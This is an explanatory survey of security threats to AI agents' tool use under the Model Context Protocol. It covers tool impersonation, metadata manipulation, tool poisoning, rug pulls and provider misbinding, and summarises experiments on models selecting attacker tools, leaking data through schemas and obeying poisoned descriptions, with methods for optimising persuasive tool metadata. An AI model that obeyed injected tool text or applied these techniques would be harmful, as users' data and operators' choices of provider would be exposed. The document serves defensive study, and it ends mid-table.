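# Security threats to AI agents' tool use at selection time and at execution time

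## How an AI agent chooses and runs a tool

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal by taking actions as well as writing text. It acts through tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. The model outputs a request to use a tool, and the surrounding software runs it. Many tools come from outside providers, the people or organisations that publish tools and maintain their code. Providers offer their tools to anyone whose agent might need them, often through a registry, which is a catalogue from which agents or their operators obtain tools.

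The model chooses tools by reading descriptions written by their providers, without seeing the code. Attackers can exploit this at two stages. Selection time covers the discovery, admission, retrieval and choice of tools, up to the point where the agent sends a call. An attacker at this stage tries to make the agent pick the wrong tool or take in instructions along with a tool's description. Execution time runs from when the agent sends the call to when it uses the result. During this stage, the tool's code may do something the agent's operator did not expect.

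Much of the research concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, through which an agent's software lists and calls tools. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. By July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project that maintains it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

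### One tool from publication to result

In an MCP deployment, the host is the application the user works in, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. A client inside the host connects to a server, which offers the tools. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a threat analysis by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes deployments by where the server's code comes from, where it runs and what it can reach. Where the code runs matters because an operator can at least inspect a program on the firm's own machines, while the code of a remote server stays with its provider.

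Take a currency converter. A small software company publishes it, and an accounting firm's agent uses it to turn foreign receipts into euros. The company writes the code and also a tool definition (the tool's metadata), which is what the model reads when it decides whether and how to call the tool. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives a definition these main fields:

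| Field | What it holds | The converter's entry |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | the identifier that a call uses | `convert_currency` |
| `description` | an account of the function in ordinary language | converts an amount at today's rate |
| `inputSchema` | the names and types of the arguments | amount, source currency, target currency |
| `outputSchema` (optional) | the form of the result | converted amount, rate, date |
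| `annotations` (optional) | hints about behaviour | read-only; contacts outside systems |

The provider controls every field in the tool's definition. Nothing in the protocol derives the definition from the code or checks one against the other. As *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues) observes, agent applications must therefore trust that a third party's documentation matches the tool's behaviour. The same is true of annotations. A server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files, as the Model Context Protocol maintainers warn in a March 2026 post.

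Next, the accounting firm's administrator admits the tool by connecting its server to the agent. The administrator can look up the publisher and read the documentation, and perhaps the code. The model receives none of this information. This step is important because, according to the same Model Context Protocol post, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and draw no further distinctions.

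The client then sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. The provider controls each response, whose contents may change from week to week and vary with the caller's permissions. The response also specifies how long the client may reuse its copy, which is five minutes in the specification's example. The fields that Model Context Protocol lists for a definition don't include a version number or a signature. To detect whether a definition has changed since the administrator approved it, a client has to keep the approved text and compare it with the current one.

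The client can put the definitions of a dozen tools into the model's context, the text the model works from. Thousands of definitions are too many, so a search component picks a shortlist. It commonly converts the user's request and each tool description into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and keeps the tools whose descriptions most closely match the request. The operator controls the search component, but the tool providers control the descriptions it searches. The model cannot choose the honest converter if the search leaves it off the shortlist.

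The model now has the operator's instructions, the user's request and the shortlisted tool definitions. It generates a tool name the same way it generates any other text, without looking up who published each tool. Two servers may both offer a tool called `convert_currency`, since MCP treats tool names as unique only within a single server. The specification recommends that clients distinguish such tools, for instance by prefixing each name with a server identifier. It warns against using the server's self-declared name as that identifier, because two servers can share the same name.

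After choosing a tool, the model fills in its arguments, which here are 84.50, US dollars and euros. The provider's input schema defines which arguments exist, but the model chooses their values and can draw on anything in its context, including text unrelated to the receipt. According to an Internet-Draft (a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, the Internet's main standards body), anyone who can influence the content the model processes can also influence the arguments, so servers should treat all arguments as untrusted.

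Selection time ends when the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request. The specification recommends that the client show the arguments before sending them and that a person be able to refuse the call, but an application can ignore both recommendations and still use the protocol. According to Microsoft's developer guidance, the protocol lacks a built-in checkpoint to determine, before execution, whether the agent may call that tool with those arguments at that time.

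The provider controls what happens while the tool runs. The model receives no information until a reply arrives, and neither does the client, unless the code runs on machines where the operator has set up monitoring. The reply may also be a request for more input, such as a username, in which case the client collects the answer and repeats the call with it attached.

Finally, the tool returns its result as text, images, links or structured data, and the client adds it to the model's context. If the provider declared an output schema, the server must follow it and the client should check that it did. This check covers only the format of the result, so a wrong exchange rate would still pass if it is a number. Clients should also pass the tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. As a result, even a failed call adds text from the provider to the model's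 context.

### Descriptions as documentation and as input

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where a model will process it, and the model follows that text as an instruction. This works because the operator's rules, the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results all reach the model as text in one context. Developers train models to give some of these sources more authority than others, but models do not reliably follow that ranking. The Model Context Protocol maintainers state that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web page, an email or a calendar event.

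A tool's description is an especially awkward case because it is supposed to influence the model. Good documentation includes guidance, such as to use three-letter currency codes or to ask for the date if the receipt has none. The Model Context Protocol specification encourages this, suggesting that the description of a tool for creating shopping baskets state how long baskets last, so that the model can consider this when deciding whether to create one. No formal property distinguishes such guidance from a sentence that asks the model to copy the user's last message into an argument. Both are advice from the provider about how to use a tool, and the model receives both in the same way.

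Names for these attacks vary. CoSAI names them by what carries the attack: "tool poisoning" for malicious metadata that arrives through `tools/list`, "resource content poisoning" for instructions hidden in the data a tool fetches, and "prompt injection" for the user's own prompt. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on what agents load and read while running, uses "indirect prompt injection" for instructions hidden in any outside source that the agent processes. The broader usage is handier because it treats prompt injection as the mechanism and tool poisoning as one way to trigger it.

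### The converter with one thing changed

Suppose the honest converter does what its definition states, contacts one exchange-rate service and stores nothing.

A stranger could publish a second `convert_currency` with a near-identical description, and the accounting firm's agent could pick that one. Passing a tool off as another provider's is called impersonation, and the agent's resulting wrong choice is called provider misbinding. Even if the stranger's code converts dollars correctly, the firm's figures have gone to someone the administrator never approved. The NSA reports that some MCP software resolves tool names automatically from public registries or local modules, and that attackers have used colliding names to get their own code loaded.

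The original company could leave the converter's code unchanged but rewrite its description so that the converter appears to suit every financial task. This is metadata manipulation, which means writing a tool's definition to bias the agent's choice or direct its other actions. If the new description also contains instructions for the model to follow, it is tool poisoning. In either case the converter still converts correctly, so testing its arithmetic would not reveal the problem.

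In behavioural drift, a tool's code changes after approval while its definition stays the same. For example, three weeks after the administrator connects the server, it starts sending a copy of every amount to a second address. This is a rug pull, because the change is deliberate and harmful. Drift can also be innocent but still cause problems, as when the company switches to a rate source that does not update at weekends and the accountant gets wrong figures.

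A tool contract is what the provider declares about a tool's inputs, outputs, permissions, external connections and side effects. A tool can violate its contract without changing over time. If the converter declares a single rate service but has contacted another address since its first day, comparing its behaviour with the declaration would reveal the violation, while comparing this week's behaviour with last week's would not. Checking against the declaration would miss a converter that begins to return slightly worse rates, because it has drifted without breaking its contract. The rug pull with the second address is drift, and it is also a violation if the permitted addresses were declared. An MCP definition has no standard field for declaring them. The closest is the `openWorldHint` annotation, which records only whether the tool deals with outside entities at all.

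### Where the two stages come from

The grouping of these four threats into two stages goes back to Issue #141 in CoSAI's secure-ai-tooling code repository. Nik Kale, whom VentureBeat describes as a principal engineer and a CoSAI contributor, filed the issue. The repository holds the CoSAI Risk Map, which CoSAI presents as a framework for identifying, analysing and mitigating security risks in AI systems. Anyone may file an issue there without sponsorship.

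Kale described the submission in VentureBeat in May 2026. It concerned the poisoning of tool registries, and Kale expected it to become a single entry. The repository's maintainer split it into two issues, one for selection-time threats (impersonation and metadata manipulation) and the other for execution-time threats (behavioural drift and contract violation). Kale does not say whether either issue became an entry in the map.

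The division between selection time and execution time began as one maintainer's way of sorting a report, with no measurements behind it. The better argument for it is that a defender can examine different things at each stage. Before the call, there is only text and perhaps provenance, which is verifiable evidence of who published an artifact and how it was built. Once the tool runs, the defender can also examine its behaviour. Kale's main complaint in VentureBeat is that the software industry's existing controls, such as code signing, deal only with the artifact. A tool with a manipulated description can carry a valid signature. So can a tool whose provider changes what the server does weeks later, because the signed artifact has not changed. Kale proposes a proxy that checks each call against a declaration of the tool's behaviour.

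CoSAI's own threat analysis, which its governing board approved in January 2026, groups nearly forty threats into twelve categories by what failed, rather than by the two stages. It puts tool poisoning under the failure to separate data from control and look-alike names under missing integrity checks, whereas Kale's scheme puts both at selection time. CoSAI's categories may be more useful to an engineer deciding which security control to build, while the stages are more useful for deciding when to look for threats.

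### Three phases and four invariants

Yang and colleagues cut the process more finely. In their *discovery* phase the agent resolves an intention, such as converting this receipt, into the identifier of a tool:

$$f_{\text{resolve}}(\text{Intent}) \to \text{Tool}_{\text{ID}}$$

An attacker adds something to the descriptions, metadata or retrieved text. The function takes this addition, which the survey writes as $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$, as an input alongside the intention and returns the identifier of the attacker's tool.

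*Implementation* turns the identifier into running code. Attacks here leave the choice correct and corrupt what executes, for example through a hidden trigger in the tool or through a malicious package that the tool pulls in during installation. *Invocation* is the call itself:

$$\text{Invoke}(T, \theta, \mathcal{C}) \to (o, \Delta)$$

$T$ is the tool, $\theta$ the arguments, $\mathcal{C}$ the execution context (including credentials and accessible resources), $o$ the output and $\Delta$ the side effects. For the converter, $o$ is an amount in euros and $\Delta$ should be empty.

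According to the survey, secure tool use depends on four invariants, conditions that must always hold, and a breach of any one is enough to cause harm. *Identity integrity* fails when the agent mistakes the stranger's converter for the company's. *Semantic binding*, the match between what the user wants and what the tool is for, fails when an inflated description leads the agent to choose the converter for a job it cannot do. *Implementation integrity* fails when altered code runs under the approved name. *Authority bounding* fails when a call uses more power than the task justifies, for example when the agent passes the converter a credential that also gives access to the firm's bank account.

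The separate implementation phase improves on a two-stage model because it covers the interval between choosing a tool and calling it, when an installer can already do damage. The phase fits local tools best. When the converter runs on its provider's server, the accounting firm's agent loads nothing and cannot observe the phase. The four invariants also do not fully cover the survey's own cases. Manipulated arguments to a genuine tool, called with legitimate credentials, violate what Yang and colleagues call "semantic constraint binding", which is not one of the four.

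Their invocation phase also includes attacks that use legitimate tools. An agent with broad permissions may carry out an injected instruction through a payment tool that works exactly as its provider declared. None of the converter's four variants covers this case, because each starts from a fault in the tool or its definition.

MCP Security Bench, a set of tests for attacks on agents that use the protocol, divides tool use into planning, invocation and response handling. Its planning stage corresponds roughly to selection time. The more useful difference from the two-stage scheme is that it treats the agent's handling of the reply as a separate stage. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, the tool phases end with the output $o$, and the danger that the output contains instructions belongs to a separate branch on data. The two-stage scheme includes the reply in execution time but does not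 separate it from the run, although they need different checks. A defender has to monitor connections and files during the run and inspect the reply's text before it reaches the model.

### Descriptions that redirect a later call

The `tools/call` request clearly separates selection from execution when an agent has one tool, but much less clearly when it has several. Suppose the accounting firm's agent also has an email tool, and the converter's definition includes a sentence about how to address outgoing mail. A user asks the agent to send an invoice. The converter's definition is in the context while the model fills in the email tool's arguments, and the invoice goes to the wrong address. The email tool is genuine and worked as described. Monitoring the converter's execution would not reveal the attack, because the converter never ran.

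The NSA recounts a case in which researchers demonstrated such an attack on a client connected to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose message data from the WhatsApp server without notifying the user. The malicious server had also presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use. The attack combined a changed definition, a poisoned description and harm done through another server's working tool. Replacing the description faced few obstacles because a connected server can often change its capabilities or access to data without new approval.

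In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) review 66 studies and argue that sorting threats along any single dimension, including life-cycle stage, can hide an attack's path. An attack can enter across one trust boundary, corrupt something else and cause harm in a third place. They instead tag each threat with the surfaces it affects, the boundaries it crosses, the security properties it violates and the kinds of agent in which researchers have tested it. They deliberately leave out the order of events, which is what life-cycle stages record.

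Whether a redirected call does serious damage depends on what else the agent can reach. The Model Context Protocol maintainers use software developer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that data theft becomes possible when an agent can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the maintainers assess risk across the whole session. Reviewing the converter alone therefore cannot show whether it is safe to connect.

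The two stages still work as categories if we classify each attack by the stage where it enters and separately record where the harm appears. Under that rule, the WhatsApp case is a selection-time attack that causes a loss at execution time. The trusted server logs the damage, but an investigator would find only valid calls from an authorised client there.

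## Impersonation: choosing a tool from the wrong provider

To impersonate a provider, an attacker only has to publish a tool and get its server connected to the same agent. The attacker doesn't have to break into the honest provider's server, the agent or the network. At the accounting firm, the stranger's `convert_currency` appears in the same list as the approved one when a receipt comes in.

### Why a tool name is not an identity

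A tool's name identifies it only within one server's list. Even there, Model Context Protocol recommends unique names but does not require them. A definition may also include a display title and an icon, and a server can attach its own name to each result, but the provider supplies all of these. Under the base protocol's rules, a server's description of itself is self-reported and unverified, and clients should not rely on it for security decisions.

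The client knows which connection each tool definition arrived on, but that helps only if it uses the information when it makes the call. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) found that one popular host, the code editor Cursor, did not. Cursor put a server name in front of each tool name, much as the specification recommends, but ignored this prefix when it ran the tool. In the test, two servers each offered a tool called `send_email`. The model picked the second server's tool, with the correct prefix, but Cursor ran the first server's. It always ran whichever of the two came first in the list, which followed the order of servers in the user's configuration file. A better model would not have helped, because the model had chosen correctly. Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, the other hosts in the study, did not have this fault.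 Cursor classified the report as a functional issue.

### Exact names, near names and claimed authority

The most direct impersonation copies a tool's name exactly. In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) describe how an attacker's server might offer a "SecureDocs Scanner" with the same description, schema and claimed company as the real one. The client may list both and leave the user to guess, or it may merge them as duplicates and keep whichever it discovered first. Bhatt and colleagues call this tool poisoning, although a copied definition needs no hidden instructions.

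Tool squatting, in its narrow sense, means registering a tool under a name nearly identical to another tool's, such as `convert_currency_v1`. The term comes from domain squatting, the registration of web addresses that resemble someone else's. *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) defines it more broadly, as any deceptive registration or representation of a tool that aims to mislead agents or exploit the way they discover tools. In both of the paper's worked examples, an insider carries out the attack without relying on a misspelt name. In one, an employee rewrites a description on the company's own server, and in the other, an administrator registers a malicious code scanner.

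An impersonating tool's name can also resemble the real one in meaning but not in spelling. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of `generate_support_incident` beside the genuine `create_support_ticket`. A spelling check would not flag this pair, but a model may well treat the two as equivalent. The catalogue also lists names that replace ordinary letters with look-alike characters. These are easier to catch because the MCP specification recommends using only ASCII letters, digits and three punctuation marks, so a client could reject names containing any other character.

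In tests, imitating a tool's name has had modest success alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, added a suffix such as "_v1" to a real tool's name and had the copy return a false error message telling the agent to do something harmful. Averaged over ten models, the attack succeeded in 14.62% of trials, where success required the agent both to choose the wrong tool and to obey its message. DeepSeek-V3.1 obeyed false errors in 85.25% of trials when it had no legitimate tool to choose, and in 13.75% when it did, which suggests that it usually picked the legitimate one. GPT-5's score of 0% is much weaker evidence about which tool it chose, because it rarely obeyed false errors anyway (1.31%).

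An impersonator can also give a tool a quite different name but describe it as the firm's approved or officially verified converter. Bhatt and colleagues point out that the protocol gives clients no way to check such a claim. A filter that compares names would not flag the tool either.

### The precedent in software packages

Programmers faced this problem earlier with packages, which are reusable pieces of code that they install from public registries such as npm. Attackers publish malicious packages in these registries under misleading names, which researchers call package confusion. *AgentGuard* (2026) sorts the names into lexical confusion (`colour-string` versus `color-string`), syntactic confusion (`nmap-python` versus `python-nmap`) and semantic confusion (`bzip` versus `bz2file`). Package names can also claim false authority, which *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply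 Chains* (2022) calls brandjacking. For example, the name `twilio-npm` suggests that the package comes from the company Twilio.

Exact copies are harder to arrange because a package registry forbids duplicate names, so the attacker needs two registries. *DONAPI* (2024) describes dependency confusion, in which the attacker finds the name of a package in a company's private registry and uploads another package to the public registry under the same name with a higher version number. The company's software then fetches the public one. This is the closest parallel to MCP, where a client merges tool lists from independent servers. But the company's software chooses the highest version, a fixed rule that an engineer can look up and change, whereas a model's choice between two tools depends on how it interprets their definitions.

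Putting the publisher in the name gives limited protection, because attackers can imitate the publisher too. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) found this in registries that use such names, with `facebook-llama` in place of `meta-llama`. A server prefix on a tool name has the same weakness, since it only helps someone who knows the right prefix. Of 240 malicious packages the paper examined, 13.3% acquired their malware five days or more after release, so an inspection on the first day would have found nothing. The paper's detector, running at a security company, found 301 confirmed attacks in its first three months.

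MCP servers already leave plenty of room for the same tricks. Many developers publish theirs on npm and add "mcp" or "server" to the name however they like. In mid-2025 Li and Gao found 408 groups of these packages whose names differed only in these additions. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. These figures measure the opportunity for confusion, not the number of attacks, since several people may honestly write a connector for the same service.

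Listings whose address is correct but whose owner could change are more worrying. Li and Gao found 212 listings in MCP registries that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again. Another 304 relied on a redirect from an account name that its owner had given up. Whoever claims one of these names can make the old link lead to a new server, so even a user who checks the address carefully would get the wrong provider.

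### Provider misbinding, stated formally

A developer chooses a package once, at installation. An agent chooses among its tools again at every request, and this repeated choice is what Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, set out to measure. They count a provider misbinding when a request meant for a legitimate provider goes to an attacker's tool. Their formal statement begins with what the model can see of a tool $t$:

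$$\text{attr}(t) = \{n(t),\ d(t),\ \sigma(t),\ m(t)\}$$

These are the name, the description, the input schema and any other metadata. The set has no $p(t)$, a verified provider identity. The attacker controls every element for its own tools and nothing else, and tries to achieve

$$\max_{\substack{\mathcal{T}_A \subseteq \mathcal{C}_A^{(v)} \\ |\mathcal{T}_A| = r}} \Pr\left[\text{Select}(q,\ \mathcal{T}_L \cup \mathcal{T}_A,\ \pi) \in \mathcal{T}_A\right]$$

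Here $q$ is the user's request, $\mathcal{T}_L$ is the set of legitimate tools, and $\pi$ is the client's way of choosing, which the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker picks $r$ tools from $\mathcal{C}_A^{(v)}$, the pool of tools built to design $v$, to maximise the probability that the client selects one of them. Anbiaee and colleagues tested designs fixed in advance and did not carry out this maximisation, so an attacker who searches for the most persuasive wording might succeed more often than they reported.

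### The experiment

The legitimate server offered one tool, `data_fetch_and_store`, which fetches a dataset and stores it at a given destination. A second server, controlled by the attacker, offered one rival tool. The rival's name was either an exact copy or unrelated to the task. Its description was unrelated, copied word for word, or "authority-enhanced", meaning it described the same task and added one claim of approval and one about security or control. Its schema took either the arguments the task needs (compatible) or unrelated ones (incompatible). Combining these options gave twelve conditions.

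The researchers wrote ten versions of the same request, five in ordinary wording and five that stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. They ran each version five times per condition on each of five models, which gives 50 trials per condition and model and 3,000 in all. A trial could end with the attacker's tool ($A$), the legitimate tool ($L$), a request for clarification ($C$) or no execution ($F$). The violation rate is the attacker's share:

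$$VR = \frac{A}{A + L + C + F}$$

The clarification rate uses $C$ as the numerator instead. Another measure, resolved binding stability, is the fraction of pairs of consecutive runs of the same request in which both runs chose the same tool from the same provider. A run that ends in a question can't contribute to it.

Every trial produced an execution or a question. In four of the twelve conditions (C01, C02, C03 and C05), every model chose the legitimate tool every time. In all four, the attacker's tool had an unrelated name, as well as an unrelated description, an incompatible schema or both. The table shows the violation rate followed by the clarification rate, in per cent, for the other eight conditions.

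| Condition | Name | Description | Schema | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C04 | unrelated | copied | compatible | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| C06 | unrelated | authority | compatible | 4 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 42 / 56 | 0 / 22 |
| C07 | exact | unrelated | incompatible | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 2 |
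| C08 | exact | unrelated | compatible | 12 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 28 / 0 | 60 / 22 | 0 / 22 |
| C09 | exact | copied | incompatible | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 46 | 0 / 22 |
| C10 | exact | copied | compatible | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 84 / 16 | 6 / 94 |
| C11 | exact | authority | incompatible | 4 / 0 | 18 / 0 | 56 / 0 | 2 / 52 | 0 / 24 |
| C12 | exact | authority | compatible | 96 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 70 / 30 | 26 / 74 |

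### What made the models choose the attacker's tool

An exact name alone almost never worked. In C07, the attacker's tool had the right name but the wrong description and arguments, and it was selected in one trial out of 250. Copying the description as well produced no violations (C09). Making the schema compatible, with everything else unchanged, raised the mean violation rate across the five models from 0 to 0.78 (C10). The C09 result fits poorly with *MCP-38*, which describes tool selection as purely semantic, with models choosing the tool whose name and description seem most relevant.

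Anbiaee and colleagues call schema compatibility the strongest common amplifier, and it is, but only by a small margin. C04 and C10 differ only in the name, and the mean rate rises from 0.04 in C04 to 0.78 in C10. C08 and C10 differ only in the description, and the mean rate rises from 0.28 to 0.78. The attack loses most of its success if any one of the three fields doesn't match. This is a small obstacle for an attacker, since anyone who can connect to the honest server can read its definitions and copy all three fields.

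The models chose the legitimate tool in none of the 250 C10 trials; they either chose the attacker's tool or asked a question. If they had been guessing between two near-identical entries, they should have chosen the legitimate one some of the time. The copied name and description gave them no reason to prefer the attacker's, so something else probably decided the choice, perhaps the position in the list or a difference between the schemas. Anbiaee and colleagues did not include tool order among their factors. The 100% rates may therefore depend a good deal on how this client presented the tools, and with a different client the models might favour the legitimate tool for no better reason.

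That explanation doesn't apply to C06, because the two tools looked different. The attacker's tool had an unrelated name, a compatible schema and a description that claimed authority. DeepSeek V3 chose it in half the trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42% and Qwen3.7 Max in 20%. When a plain copied description replaced the authority claim (C04), only DeepSeek V3 ever chose the attacker's tool. Claiming authority had no effect when the schema was incompatible and the name unrelated (C05). A client that rejects duplicate names would stop C10 but not C06, which is one argument for tying each tool to a verified provider.

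### Clarification and stability

Claude Sonnet 5 had by far the lowest violation rates because it asked the user questions. In C10 it did so in 94% of trials and called the attacker's tool in the other 6%. Asking avoids the immediate harm because no data leaves until the user answers. It is also a reasonable response to an ambiguous request such as "convert this receipt", which does not name a provider.

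Asking the user does not establish the provider's identity, because the user has to rely on the same names and descriptions that the model could not decide between, and the attacker wrote half of them. An agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask. In C10 and C12, Claude Sonnet 5 never proceeded with the legitimate tool, so the attacker kept the legitimate provider from being used even when the model did not call the attacker's tool. In C12, which added an authority claim to the exact name and compatible schema, the model called the attacker's tool without asking in 26% of trials.

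Stability is an even worse guide to safety. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 all had a perfect stability score of 1.00 in C10 because they chose the attacker every time. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.00 because it asked questions, which never count as resolved choices. A tester who repeated a request five times and looked for consistent behaviour would have passed the three models that chose the attacker.

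In C06, Qwen3.7 Max had a violation rate of 20% and a stability of 1.00. Both can be true only if two of the ten wordings led it to choose the attacker's tool on all five runs and the other eight never did. Its choice in these runs therefore depended entirely on the wording, although the 20% rate could be mistaken for a one-in-five chance on every request.

### Other names, other wordings and more tools

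The main experiment used one unrelated name and one authority claim, so Anbiaee and colleagues repeated the relevant conditions with five of each. With five unrelated names (250 trials per condition and model), the violation rate stayed at zero in C01, C02, C03 and C05. Violations still occurred in C06, but the rate depended on the name more than the main table suggests. GPT-5.4's mean violation rate in C06 was 24.8%, against 4% in the main experiment, and ranged from zero with one name to a substantial rate with another. DeepSeek V3's mean rose to 69.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 still never chose the attacker and asked in 22.4% of trials.

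Rewording the authority claim made less difference. Across five wordings, the mean violation rate in C12 was 98% for GPT-5.4, 100% for Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3, 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. These means were all within two percentage points of the main results.

The researchers gave the attacker one, three, five or ten tools at once in the six exact-name conditions, using near-identical names where the client did not permit duplicates. Adding tools made a difference only where the attack did not already succeed every time. Going from one tool to ten raised GPT-5.4's violation rate from 0% to 34% in C09 and from 4% to 28% in C07, so a bare name collision is harmless only when the attacker has a single tool. Qwen3.7 Max's rate rose from 40% to 100% in C08.

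Claude Sonnet 5 mostly responded to the extra tools by asking for clarification more often. Its clarification rate reached 100% with ten tools in C09 and C11, although the attacker's tools in those conditions couldn't accept the right arguments. That could be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop people using a competitor's tool. By contrast, DeepSeek V3's violation rate fell from 28% to 0 in C08 and from 56% to 0 in C11. Anbiaee and colleagues describe this as a redistribution of the model's choices but don't explain what causes it.

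### One task and two servers

All these figures come from one harmless task, with one legitimate tool and one attacker's server. The rates might be quite different for payment or email tools, or for clients that search a large catalogue first or ask the user to confirm each call. Two of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, predate 2026, the year of the study.

The 95% intervals that Anbiaee and colleagues report treat the 50 trials in each condition as independent, but the trials are ten wordings repeated five times each. If a model answers a given wording the same way on every run, there are only ten independent observations. This matters a good deal for the middling rates in C06, C08 and C11, but hardly at all for the jump from C09 to C10, which is far too large to be an accident of wording.

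The experiment also measures only the last step, the model's choice between the two tools, with the attacker's server already connected and both tools always shown to the model. The accounting firm's chance of a misbinding is a rate like those in the table, multiplied by the chance that an administrator admits the attacker's server and by the chance that its tool reaches the shortlist.

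## Manipulated names, descriptions and schemas

The models in Anbiaee and colleagues' experiment saw both tools in every trial. In a registry of thousands of tools, the attacker's tool first has to reach the shortlist, and its provider can write the definition to help it get there. The provider can also use the definition for tool poisoning, which works even if the agent never chooses the tool.

### Reaching the shortlist and winning the choice

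In a large tool library, a search component called a retriever shortlists tools, and the model picks one from the list. The attacker has to succeed at both steps. The model never sees a persuasive description if the retriever leaves the tool out, and a description full of search terms may get the tool shortlisted, but the model may still pick a better one.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack designed to get a malicious tool retrieved and then selected. The tool's description joins two passages end to end, $R \oplus S$. The first, $R$, resembles the requests that the attacker wants to capture, so that the retriever ranks the tool highly. The second, $S$, persuades the model to pick the tool. The attacker writes the tool's name by hand.

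The attacker knows the target task, such as converting currency, but cannot see the registry's other tools, the retriever, the model or the users' requests, and cannot send test queries to the agent. The attacker therefore practises on substitutes: a few invented requests, an invented library, another retriever and another model. The aim is to find the tool document that wins most often in practice:

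$$\max_{d}\ \frac{\left|\{\,q \in Q : M(q,\ L(q,d)) = d\,\}\right|}{|Q|}$$

Here $d$ is the attacker's tool document (the tool's name and description) and $Q$ is the set of invented requests. $L(q,d)$ is the shortlist that the substitute retriever returns for request $q$ when the invented library also contains $d$. The substitute model $M$ picks one document from that list, and the fraction is the share of invented requests for which it picks $d$.

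Wording changes in discrete steps, so the usual methods for maximising a smooth function do not apply directly. Shi and colleagues optimise $R$ and $S$ separately. A language model writes $R$ by summarising what a tool would have to do to serve the invented requests. It then proposes variants of $S$. The substitute model chooses among the tools with each variant in place, and the most successful variants go into the next round. Another version of the attack uses gradients to estimate how changing each word would alter the substitute models' output.

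The researchers tested both versions on two public tool collections, MetaTool (199 tools) and ToolBench (9,650), using seven target tasks with 100 wordings of each. Against GPT-4o, the gradient-free version succeeded in 96.43% of trials on MetaTool and 85.14% on ToolBench. On ToolBench, a single malicious document reached the top five in 95.14% of trials.

A further test on one MetaTool task measured the effect of each passage. With the full description, the model chose the tool in 99% of trials. With $R$ alone, the tool always reached the shortlist, but the model chose it in only 5% of trials. With $S$ alone, the tool reached the shortlist in 65% of trials and was chosen in 63%, so the model picked it almost every time it was shortlisted. When the description was simply a command to output the tool's name, the model chose the tool in only 4.14% of MetaTool trials, largely because the retriever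 seldom returned it.

All eight target models date from 2023 and 2024. The test prompt told the model to choose exactly one tool, which ruled out the clarifying questions that Claude Sonnet 5 often asked in the misbinding experiment. Success rates could be much lower against a current agent that can ask the user questions.

### Persuasion without commands

A description can win without containing any instruction to the model. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, used a language model to propose names, descriptions and parameter lists for a malicious tool, then let a simulated agent choose between that tool and ordinary ones. Each proposal received a score:

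$$V = p + \lambda\,(p - p_{\text{parent}})$$

Here $p$ is the share of test requests for which the agent chose the tool, $p_{\text{parent}}$ is that share for the proposal from which the new one was derived, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to improvement. Each new round started from the best proposals of the previous one. Words such as "comprehensive" made the agent especially likely to choose the tool.

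In ten simulated workplaces, when the attacker knew the agent's field and its tools, agents invoked the attacker's tool in 95.58% of trials with Gemma 3 27B, 94.80% with Llama 3.3 70B, 94.54% with Qwen2.5 32B and 81.43% with GPT-4o-mini. Without that knowledge, the rates fell to 83.10%, 76.55%, 38.95% and 23.10%, respectively. All four models were released between mid-2024 and early 2025. The higher rates are probably more relevant for specialised tools, since someone who publishes a malicious currency converter can guess what sort of agent will use it.

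A provider could achieve most of this success with a chatbot, without the elaborate search. When Mo and colleagues just prompted a language model to write attractive metadata, the result still worked in 72.40% to 90.40% of trials with a known field.

Mo and colleagues also used the input schema to extract data. They gave each agent an invented personal profile of eleven fields and instructed it not to disclose the profile. The attacker's tool listed fields like these among its parameters, and the agents filled them in. The three open-weight models still completed at least 97% of their tasks, so a user would have had little reason to investigate.

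Other attackers may only want more business. In *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is a provider competing with four others whose tools do the same job, so an even split would give each about 20% of the calls. The provider can read its rivals' tool definitions and see usage statistics. A language model rewrites the tool's name and description over ten rounds, guided by how often the agent chose the previous version. The paper compares this method with a fixed suffix of a few sentences, which claim that the tool is the most effective one and that OpenAI and more than 100,000 users trust it. The table shows the percentage of calls that went to the promoted tool.

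| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | Fixed suffix |
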